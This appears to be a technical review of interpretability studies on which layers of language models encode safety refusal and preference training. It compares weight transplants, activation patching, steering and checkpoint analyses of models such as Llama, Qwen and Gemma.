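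$$\lVert P_1 - P_r \rVert_F^2 = 1 + r - 2 = r - 1.$$

The 1 and the $r$ are the dimensions of the two spaces, and the 2 is twice their one-dimensional overlap. The error is zero if refusal has one direction, but if it has several, more data cannot reduce the error. A curve that follows a single direction through the layers could therefore miss a layer that encodes refusal mainly in other directions. Those directions may have little effect on behaviour, since the calculation measures geometry and not causal effect.

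### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two sets of prompts could represent either the harm in the request or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by using the model's mistakes, where it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

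They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at two tokens: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the chat template, which follows it. For each layer they computed the average activation $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ of refused harmful requests and the average $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ of accepted harmless ones. They then placed each mistake by

$$s_\ell(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{acc}}),$$

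which is positive if the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, requests mostly clustered by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful one or refuse a harmless one. At the last token of the chat template, which follows the request, they clustered by whether the model refused them. Clustering by harm appeared across the layers, while clustering by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. So refusal and the recognition of harm differ more by token than by layer, and a study that records only the last token of the prompt will mostly capture refusal.

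The two directions also have different effects when used for steering. Adding either one to Llama-3's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the time, and the refusal direction at layer 11, where it refused 100% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The right answer for a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Steering can therefore make a model refuse a request without making it classify the request as harmful.

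When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed, and the separate measure of refusal showed similar results. Since the models' behaviour did change, the fine-tuning may have altered how later processing uses the representations of harmfulness and refusal. But both measures are averaged over all layers, so a change in only a few layers could easily have gone unnoticed.

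Refusing for safety reasons is also distinct from declining to answer for other reasons. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the safety-refusal direction in 11 models with the direction that separates impossible questions from answerable ones. The average cosine between them was 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The models rarely used refusal phrases for impossible questions, even when their activations indicated a problem. Safety training seems to have linked refusal to one kind of problem with a request, so the depth measured for safety refusal may not apply to the other ways a model declines.

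### Transplanting a safety-trained model's weights

None of these measurements shows which weights training changed to produce refusal. Zong and colleagues tested that with their weight transplants, published in August 2026, in two pairs of models:

- RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 28 layers each. The safety training of RealSafe used about 15,000 examples, a third of them attempts to get round refusal.
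- A safety-tuned Llama called saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers each.

The largest test used the RealSafe pair and 200 prompts that only the safety-trained model refused. Of these, 100 were harmful and 100 were harmless prompts it refused by mistake. The counts show how much of each kind of refusal the copied weights restored.

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
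|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 each | 0 each |
| MLPs of layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLPs restored far more refusals than attention did. This also held in the other pair and on all three smaller sets of harmful prompts, where the MLPs restored at least 2.7 times as many. Attention still matters in combination, because copying the MLPs and the attention weights separately restored at most 69 of the 100 refusals in total, leaving at least 31 that neither could restore alone. In this pair, copying the MLPs as a whole also brought back a third of the mistaken refusals along with the wanted ones.

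The evidence for a particular depth is much weaker. Zong and colleagues reported that, of the seven four-layer blocks of MLPs, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, at 13. Those layers lie between about a quarter and two fifths of the way up, close to the safety layers of Li, Yao and colleagues. But 13 is only about a fifth of the 61 refusals that all the MLPs restored together, and an even spread over the seven blocks would give each almost 9. The next-best block, layers 20 to 23, restored 11, and a difference of two prompts in 100 could easily be chance, especially since the models sampled their answers with some randomness.

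Zong and colleagues also stress that layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches on the smaller sets, one for each pair of models and each benchmark. Each set had only 30 prompts, and the block never led by more than one refusal. For the RealSafe pair, it restored 7 refusals against the runner-up's 6 on one benchmark and 10 against 9 on another, and it tied with four other blocks at 3 on the third. For the Llama pair, it led 2 to 1 on one benchmark and 1 to 0 on another, and no block restored any refusals on the third. The researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. Ranking first in all six searches is some evidence that the block matters for refusal, but it does not show that refusal is concentrated there.

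The rest of the experiment suggests that refusal training is spread widely across the layers. The second half of the RealSafe network restored almost twice as many refusals as the first half, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. When the researchers added MLP blocks one at a time, the three that helped most after layers 8 to 11 were all in layers 16 to 27, and these four blocks together restored 52 refusals. On one of the smaller benchmarks, adding the seventh block raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9 to 11, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 24 to 19.

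The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern. The first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three benchmarks, and the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. Li, Yao and colleagues had seen something similar when they copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its base model. The hybrid answered questions more sensibly but still did not refuse harmful ones. "Localised" is therefore a fair description of the split between MLPs and attention, but it applies only loosely to depth, and the half that restored more refusals differs between the two pairs.

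### Late peaks under three training objectives

In September 2026, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem reported in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the causal effects on refusal are largest in late layers. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request is safe, and ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The two supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its results may reflect the data as well as the training objective.

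Their patching experiment runs a harmful prompt and a harmless one through the same tuned model. At one layer at a time, they replace the harmful prompt's residual stream with the harmless prompt's. They then measure the gap between the scores of the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. The effect is how much the patch changes this gap, as a fraction of the difference in the gap between the two prompts. The effect was largest in late layers for all three architectures and all three objectives.

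Zong and colleagues compared two models on the same prompts, so their result concerns what safety training changed. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared two kinds of prompt in the same model, so their result includes any distinction the model already had from pretraining. One would also expect a late peak from patching the whole residual stream.

The measure peaks late under all three objectives, but the resulting models refuse with very different reliability. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers 34.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. The late peak therefore doesn't explain much about what makes their refusals different, which is another reason to give it little weight.

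In Llama, after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the effect fell to its lowest point at layer 12 of 32 and then rose gradually. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that early layers detect harm and that the layers from 16 onwards carry out the refusal. On that account, the rise begins just above the layers that the scaling and transplant experiments identified.

The researchers also tested single MLPs and attention heads, but only in the five layers where patching had the largest effect, so components in the middle of the network were unlikely to appear in the results. The effects of the tested components clearly depended on the training objective. In Llama, the strongest component after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the last layer's MLP, with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several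 MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three objectives. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, divided by the average activation length to make layers comparable. After supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. They call this range the middle, but these layers are roughly 0.6 to 0.85 of the way through the models, well past the "middle" layers in the studies on safety layers. With written reasoning, the relative length grew gradually in both models, without a sharp peak.

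They then steered the models towards refusal, first at the layers where the direction was largest and then at the layers where patching had the largest effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the first set, layers 22 to 26 of 42, lowered the rate of successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points, while steering at the second, later set lowered it by 5.8. After plain supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed stable, so the earlier layers were the better place to strengthen refusal. The gap was larger in Qwen, at 28.2 points against 10.8, but steering the earlier layers also made its accuracy on those questions collapse. Some of Qwen's apparent gain in safety may therefore come from the model being too damaged to give a harmful answer.

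These results also contain some noise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed between refusal and compliance.

### Weights, representations and causal effects

Comparing results within one architecture can help show whether the disagreement comes from the methods. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a 32-layer design, and researchers have measured refusal in them in at least seven ways, though the two models received different post-training.

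| Measurement in Llama-3 or Llama-3.1 8B | Layers | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the weights of a band | 7–12 | 0.22–0.38 | Li, Yao and colleagues |
| Scaling the weights of one layer | 13 | 0.41 | Li, Li and colleagues |
| Transplanting four MLPs | 8–11 | 0.25–0.34 | Zong and colleagues |
| Steering with the harmfulness direction | 9 | 0.28 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Steering with the refusal direction | 11 | 0.34 | Zhao and colleagues |
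| Relative size of the refusal direction | 22–27 | 0.69–0.84 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Patching the residual stream | rises from 12 to a late peak | above 0.38 | Nguyen and colleagues |

Most of the disagreement comes from the methods, but it is not simply a split between weights and activations, because steering acts on activations and agrees with the experiments on weights. The results that point to early layers all come from changing something and checking whether the model refuses. Those that point to late layers come from measuring how much refusal-related signal the residual stream holds at a given depth, either by the signal's size or by the effect of replacing it. A signal that starts around layer 10 and grows as later layers add to it would produce both sets of results.

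Interventions are biased towards early layers, just as stream patching is biased towards late ones, which weakens that account. A change at layer 9 passes through 22 more layers, which can amplify it, while a change at layer 28 passes through only a few. Transplanting the two halves of the network is less prone to this bias because it covers every layer, and in the Llama pair it also favours the first half on two of three benchmarks.

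The choice of model explains some of the remaining differences. Both results for 28-layer Qwen models are at higher layers than their Llama counterparts. In the scaling test, Qwen's most sensitive single layer was 18, and in the RealSafe pair, which is built on Qwen, the second half of the layers restored more refusals than the first. RealSafe is also a reasoning model, which could have contributed, but the Qwen model in the scaling test was an ordinary instruction-tuned one. Two model families are too few to establish a rule, but they show that refusal does not always sit in layers 8 to 11.

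Wang and colleagues compared the depth at which a model represents safe behaviour with the depth at which training can produce it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction ideally represents one concept. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, safe and unsafe responses barely separated in layers 0 to 6, began to diverge in layers 7 to 14, and separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23. The separation weakened again in the last two layers.

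They then trained the model for safety with low-rank adapters, starting each one from the safety-related directions at its layer. The original model gave safe responses to 52.8% of the test prompts. A single adapter raised this to 95.4% at layer 5, 95.4% at layer 15 and 96.2% at layer 20. Adapters at four layers together gave 96.8%, and adapters at all 26 layers gave 92.4%. Layer 5 hardly distinguished safe from unsafe responses, yet training there worked about as well as training where the distinction was clearest, presumably because the later layers could build on a small early change. The depth at which refusal sits in a released model may therefore depend as much on how its developers trained it as on refusal itself.

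## Where preference training sits

Preference training covers much more than refusal, because people also choose between answers for their helpfulness, tone and honesty. These qualities have no stock phrases that researchers can count, as refusals do, so most studies measure the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer, or compare the model's weights and activations before and after training. Their results conflict even more than those for refusal, ranging from an effect concentrated around one layer to changes in every layer.

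### One layer out of sixteen

Chaudhury made the strongest claim of localisation in October 2025, concluding that preference alignment sits in a "mid-layer bottleneck". Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with 16 layers, with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of answers, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful answer. Chaudhury copied activations from the Instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how far the margin between the two answers moved towards the preferred one. Copying the middle layers moved it most, and copying the early and late layers moved it little. A lasso regression predicting this effect from the distance between the two models' activations kept only layer 8, counting from 0.

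The regression only weakly supports the claim. Its coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so patching helped least on the pairs where the two models differed most at that layer. If the difference at layer 8 carried the preference, we would expect a positive coefficient. Chaudhury calls the coefficient significant but reports no test or interval for it. With only 80 pairs, the choice of layer 8 over its neighbours may also be arbitrary.

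Chaudhury also argues that the preference occupies very few directions. Patching in only four components of the Instruct model's activations at layer 9 gave a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Those four components hold about 15% of the variance according to the text, but the table gives a ratio of 0.986, and Chaudhury does not explain the discrepancy. Neither number is much evidence about alignment, because Chaudhury decomposed the Instruct model's activations rather than their difference from the base model's. A few directions could already dominate a layer's activations before any preference training.

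The effect is also oddly large. If 160 is a change in the log-probability margin, as the method implies, the patch multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $e^{160}$. If DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ had produced a shift that large, its loss on such a pair would have fallen from 0.69 to about one ten-millionth. The patch may have transferred something besides a preference, such as the answer itself. In one variant, Chaudhury patched in activations recorded while the Instruct model processed the preferred answer, and the margin rose. Patching in activations from the rejected answer lowered it. Those activations contain information about the answer's words, so inserting them could make the words more likely regardless of what the model had learned about human preferences.

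Patching in the base model's own activations from the preferred answer would test this. Chaudhury's controls were random noise and the base model's activations copied back into itself. The second control should change nothing by construction.

### What the patch replaced

The middle peak depends on what the patch replaced. Chaudhury describes swapping a layer's "hidden states" while the model runs. In the Hugging Face software used for the experiment, that term normally means the whole residual stream after the layer. But patching the whole stream at every token should have a large effect in the last layers, as in the earlier four-layer example. Since the late layers showed little effect, the patch probably covered only some tokens, but Chaudhury does not specify which.

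If it covered only the prompt, a middle peak could appear even if training had changed every layer equally. Patched prompt tokens can influence the answer only through attention in later layers. Suppose each tuned layer adds one unit of preference to the prompt's stream, and each later layer of the base model reads from that stream equally well. A patch after the first $\ell$ layers carries $\ell$ units, and $16-\ell$ layers can still read them, so

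$$\text{effect} \propto \ell\,(16-\ell).$$

This gives 15 after the first layer, 64 after the eighth and 15 after the fifteenth. Real layers are less uniform, but the calculation shows that the patching method alone can produce a peak in the middle layers.

Chaudhury also patched in the reverse direction, from the base model into the Instruct model, and this barely changed the Instruct model's margin. Chaudhury takes this asymmetry as evidence that alignment flows from the middle layers to the output. But if the preference had to pass through a bottleneck at layer 8, replacing the activations there with the base model's should have removed it. The weak effect fits better with several layers each being able to supply the preference when another fails.

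### Two stages in one comparison

It is also unclear which kind of training the experiment located. Chaudhury labels the Instruct model "DPO" in a figure but describes it in the text as the product of supervised fine-tuning. The experiment cannot separate the two, because a finished assistant differs from its base model by the sum of two changes:

$$h^{\text{assistant}} - h^{\text{base}} = \big(h^{\text{SFT}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) + \big(h^{\text{assistant}} - h^{\text{SFT}}\big).$$

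Here SFT marks the model after supervised fine-tuning, and only the second bracket comes from preference training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the chat format, a helpful tone and often some refusals, all of which can make the answers that people prefer more likely. A patch from the finished assistant could therefore raise the margin even if there had been no preference training.

Researchers can avoid this confound by comparing models from just before and just after preference training, or by applying preference training directly to a base model. Chaudhury did neither. The result also comes from a single pair of models, a limitation Chaudhury acknowledges.

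### DPO without an earlier stage

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, an older base model with 24 layers. To train it to stop writing toxic text, they built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. After training, the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

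To find out what had changed, they looked at single neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it then adds to the stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function. In the base model, some neurons have value vectors that promote insults and obscenities. DPO barely changed these vectors, and every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier value. But small changes in many earlier neurons together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Many of the neurons that produced the shift were nominally inactive. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative activation, so a change to its value vector enters the stream with the sign reversed.

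Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458 and confirmed that the neurons still worked. In this case, the weights that training changed and the neurons whose output fell were in different places. One of the most toxic neurons was in layer 19, while the shift that suppressed it had built up over earlier layers.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, that these toxic neurons explain little of the improvement. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each base model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

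The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved the residual stream away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons in the first group, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models. The patch leaves out every neuron that moved the stream towards toxicity, which partly explains how it could beat DPO.

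The net change they measured did vary with depth. It was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and grew in later ones. However, they measured every layer against a direction taken from the last layer. An early layer could contribute to the same reduction by writing in another direction that later layers convert into this one, and this measure would not detect it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that DPO spreads its changes over many neurons, but weaker evidence that it leaves the early layers unchanged. They also tested only one simple preference, about vocabulary, which may not behave like a preference about how to treat people.

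### Sparse changes in every layer

The same spread across layers appears in the weights of released models. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning, including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly released assistant, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

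In the two models the researchers examined layer by layer, the changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers and across the matrices within each layer, except for the normalisation parameters, which hardly changed. They also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With DPO, the retrained model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 when all weights could change, so training only that subset was enough to reproduce the result.

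Supervised fine-tuning changed far more of the weights than reinforcement learning did, leaving only 6% to 15% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the data. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text close to what it already writes, which requires few changes. DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when its data was unlike the model's own text, and supervised fine-tuning left about 90% unchanged when its data came from the model's own correct answers.

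Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as "unchanged" if its stored value differs by no more than 0.00001 after training. The models store each weight in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant digits, so a weight of 0.05 has to move by about 0.00012 before the stored number changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that standard training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where smaller updates accumulate until they change the stored version. The percentages are therefore best read as counting only changes large enough to register. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, concludes that the format amplifies the sparsity but does not cause the underlying bias towards certain weights.

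Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates' rank averaged more than 99% of the maximum. This doesn't contradict Chaudhury's claim that alignment is low-rank, because the two studies measured different things. An update made of small changes scattered across a large matrix nearly always has full rank, even if a handful of directions produce most of the effect on behaviour. The even spread of the changes across layers rules out the simplest kind of localisation, in which preference training alters only a few layers, but some layers may still matter more than others.

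### Peaks that differ between models

*GRAFT* (ICML 2026) compares four instruction-tuned models with their preference-trained successors, which largely separates the effects of preference training from those of earlier training stages. The largest changes were at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the architecture.

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026), a closely related paper, explains the method. It uses the same benchmark of 20,439 prompts about values and reports several of the same figures. Its four pairs come from OLMo 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. All four have 32 layers, so if these are also the pairs in GRAFT, the peaks lie at depths of about 0.44, 0.63 and 0.91 to 0.94. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, so the four pairs represent only three architectures.

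Both papers measure what they call torsion, the amount by which activations rotate from one layer to the next. Let $C_\ell$ hold the activations of a prompt's $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$, with their average subtracted. The main measure in MENTIS is

$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\, C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1}, \qquad \tau_\ell = \Big\lVert \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^\top}{2} \Big\rVert_F.$$

The subtraction removes the symmetric part of $M_\ell$, in which two dimensions influence each other equally, and keeps the part that behaves like a rotation. The peak is the layer where $\tau_\ell$ increases most between the two models of a pair.

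This measure depends on scale as well as rotation. If preference training doubled the activations at two neighbouring layers without changing their directions, $\tau_\ell$ would become four times as large. A peak at layer 29 could therefore mean that activations in late layers grew. Neither paper tests whether the peak layers cause the change in behaviour, and the GRAFT abstract proposes them as targets for future patching.

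The two papers also differ on how much more the change affects normative concepts than factual ones. In GRAFT, torsion is 20 to 46 times as large for normative concepts. In MENTIS, the average shift is only 18% larger for normative concepts (1.74, against 1.47 for factual ones), and the largest shift belongs to "war", which the benchmark classes as factual. The papers may have used different versions of the measure for these comparisons, but a gap that depends so heavily on the version is weak evidence that preference training selectively rearranges values.

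The effect of preference training also varies with the algorithm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference-training methods on three architectures. KTO and GRPO tended to make preferences easier for a linear probe to read, while DPO and ORPO often made them harder to read. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, largely preserved the existing structure. These effects also varied with the architecture. Preferences may therefore be harder to read with a probe at a given layer after DPO than before, even if the model's behaviour has improved.

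### Which stage changes a model's values

Researchers can study when a model acquires its values by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

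Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, although neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

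Preference training then had a smaller effect. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ranked answers.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is more accurate for DPO than for the other two methods. SimPO's shift on climate change is larger than the shift on immigration that they attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca. Still, most of the changes are much smaller than the largest ones from supervised fine-tuning.

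The researchers suspected that the data was responsible, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this, they wrote pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as preferred, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO hardly changed it. With the opposing answers preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. So preference training can change a stance if the paired answers take opposing stances, but the result also depends on the algorithm and on what the model has already learned from supervised fine-tuning.

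*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) found a larger role for preference training in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. Each of the study's 43,960 queries forces a trade-off between two of 265 values, and the researchers ranked the values by how often the model's answers favoured them. The ranking changed most during the main round of supervised fine-tuning and during DPO, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning, then fell during DPO.

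Part of this pattern reflects a general tendency to refuse. For some values, the best answer on the scoring scale is nearly always a refusal, so a model that refuses more seems to hold all of them more strongly. The researchers wrote a second set of queries and scoring scales without refusals, and scores for the safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, though less closely. This suggests that one broad disposition underlies many separately named values.

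Another of their experiments shows why preference labels can be a poor guide to what a model will learn. They trained the fine-tuned Olmo model with DPO on harmlessness pairs in which the preferred answer was the safer one, and the model became less safe. Even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. DPO rewards the difference between the two answers, but it also trains the model on text that may be worse than its own.

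Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an informal 2026 update that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautioned against extending this to other model families, and Olmo's changes during DPO support that caution.

None of these checkpoint studies measured which layers changed, but they affect how to interpret the studies that did. If a model's stance on immigration came from supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, comparing its activations before and after DPO on standard data would mostly show which layers encode a preference about style. To find which layers encode the stance, one would have to compare the base model with the supervised fine-tuned one.

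## What a network can read of its own earlier processing

A trained preference is a pattern in the weights, and no layer takes the weights as input. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and passes on the product, so later layers receive only the result of using the weights. That result usually contains much less information than the weights do. Suppose training has taught a model to score hotels by

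$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_5x_5,$$

where the $x_i$ are a hotel's price, noise and three other attributes, and the $w_i$ set how much each one counts. To choose between two hotels, the model needs only the difference between their scores. If the difference is 0.4, later layers can pick the better hotel, but infinitely many sets of weights would also give 0.4. Describing the preference takes the five weights or something close to them, so the activations have to carry more information for a good report than for a good choice.

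Depth adds a second restriction, because a layer can use only what lower layers have computed. A longer prompt doesn't give the model more steps, since information also has to move up a layer each time attention carries it to another token. A 32-layer model has twenty layers left to turn a preference into a description if the preference first appears at layer 12, but only two if it first appears at layer 30.

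Two layers may be enough to make "A" more likely than "B". Describing the preference probably takes more steps, since the model has to connect it with the question, choose an attribute to mention and find a word for that attribute. The number of remaining layers matters, and so does what they have learned to do.

### Two-step questions

Factual recall shows the same limit. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall John Lennon first and then his wife, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) built 82,020 questions of this form from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. It excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where "The spouse of Imagine is" produced the right name. Among the failures, it kept only questions whose two steps the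 model answered correctly when asked separately, so the model could recall each fact but failed to combine them.

The researchers found where each name appeared by copying the residual stream from one layer into a different prompt, which makes the model describe whatever entity the copied vector represents. The performer's name appeared in early layers at the last token of "Imagine", and the spouse's name appeared in later layers at the last token of the question. When the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the performer's name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the spouse's at layer 13.5. When it failed, the performer's name first appeared at layer 11.9 on average.

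Biran and colleagues suggest that a model fails when it resolves the first step too late, after the layers that could supply the second fact have run. The timing alone is weak evidence for this. Llama 3 8B resolved the first step three layers later when it failed than when it succeeded, and the 70-billion-parameter version resolved it two layers later, out of 80. In the other four models the delay was at most 1.3 layers, and two of those models resolved the first step slightly earlier when they failed.

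Their repair experiment, called back-patching, is better evidence. They saved the stream at a later layer, reran the same prompt and wrote the saved vector into the same token at an earlier layer. The early layers could then work on a result that normally reaches only the later ones. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions. These rates are generous because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Back-patching also gives the model more computation in general, so it can't show that the model specifically needed a fact stored in the early layers. Either way, the model had the knowledge it needed but too few suitable layers left to use it.

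Later work on Anthropic's Claude models supports the order of the two steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the intermediate concept in a two-step question took effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers. These experiments do not test whether a late first step causes failures. Atkinson and colleagues' hypothesis extends the reasoning from facts to preferences, where the second step is putting the preference into words.

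### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, even if it never does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the end of the network at that token and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

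$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, so it assumes that layer $\ell$ represents words in the same way as the last layer. $J_\ell$ is averaged over many texts because the effect on a single prompt also depends on what the model is doing with the concept there. The average picks out the directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, at that point or later in the text.

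When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the spider direction for the ant direction without changing the rest of the activations, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

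The lens gave meaningful words only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Before that range its output was mostly noise, and after it the lens mostly showed the model's next output token. In a 32-layer model, the range would be roughly layers 12 to 29. A preference that first appeared at layer 30 would fall outside it, while one that first appeared at layer 12 would be at its start. Applying the range to a smaller model is a guess, though, because Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and do not know how the range changes with size.

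They also point out that the lens may fail to read the early layers. To check the lower boundary without the lens, they fed Sonnet a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way up, they switched sharply to one country or the other. The processing does change at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain information that the model can report.

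The interventions also affected what the model said about its own choices. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet answered "Soccer", but after the researchers swapped directions, it answered "Rugby". In a broader test, the researchers split the representation of a concept into the part that a few lens directions capture, about 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on the model's output.

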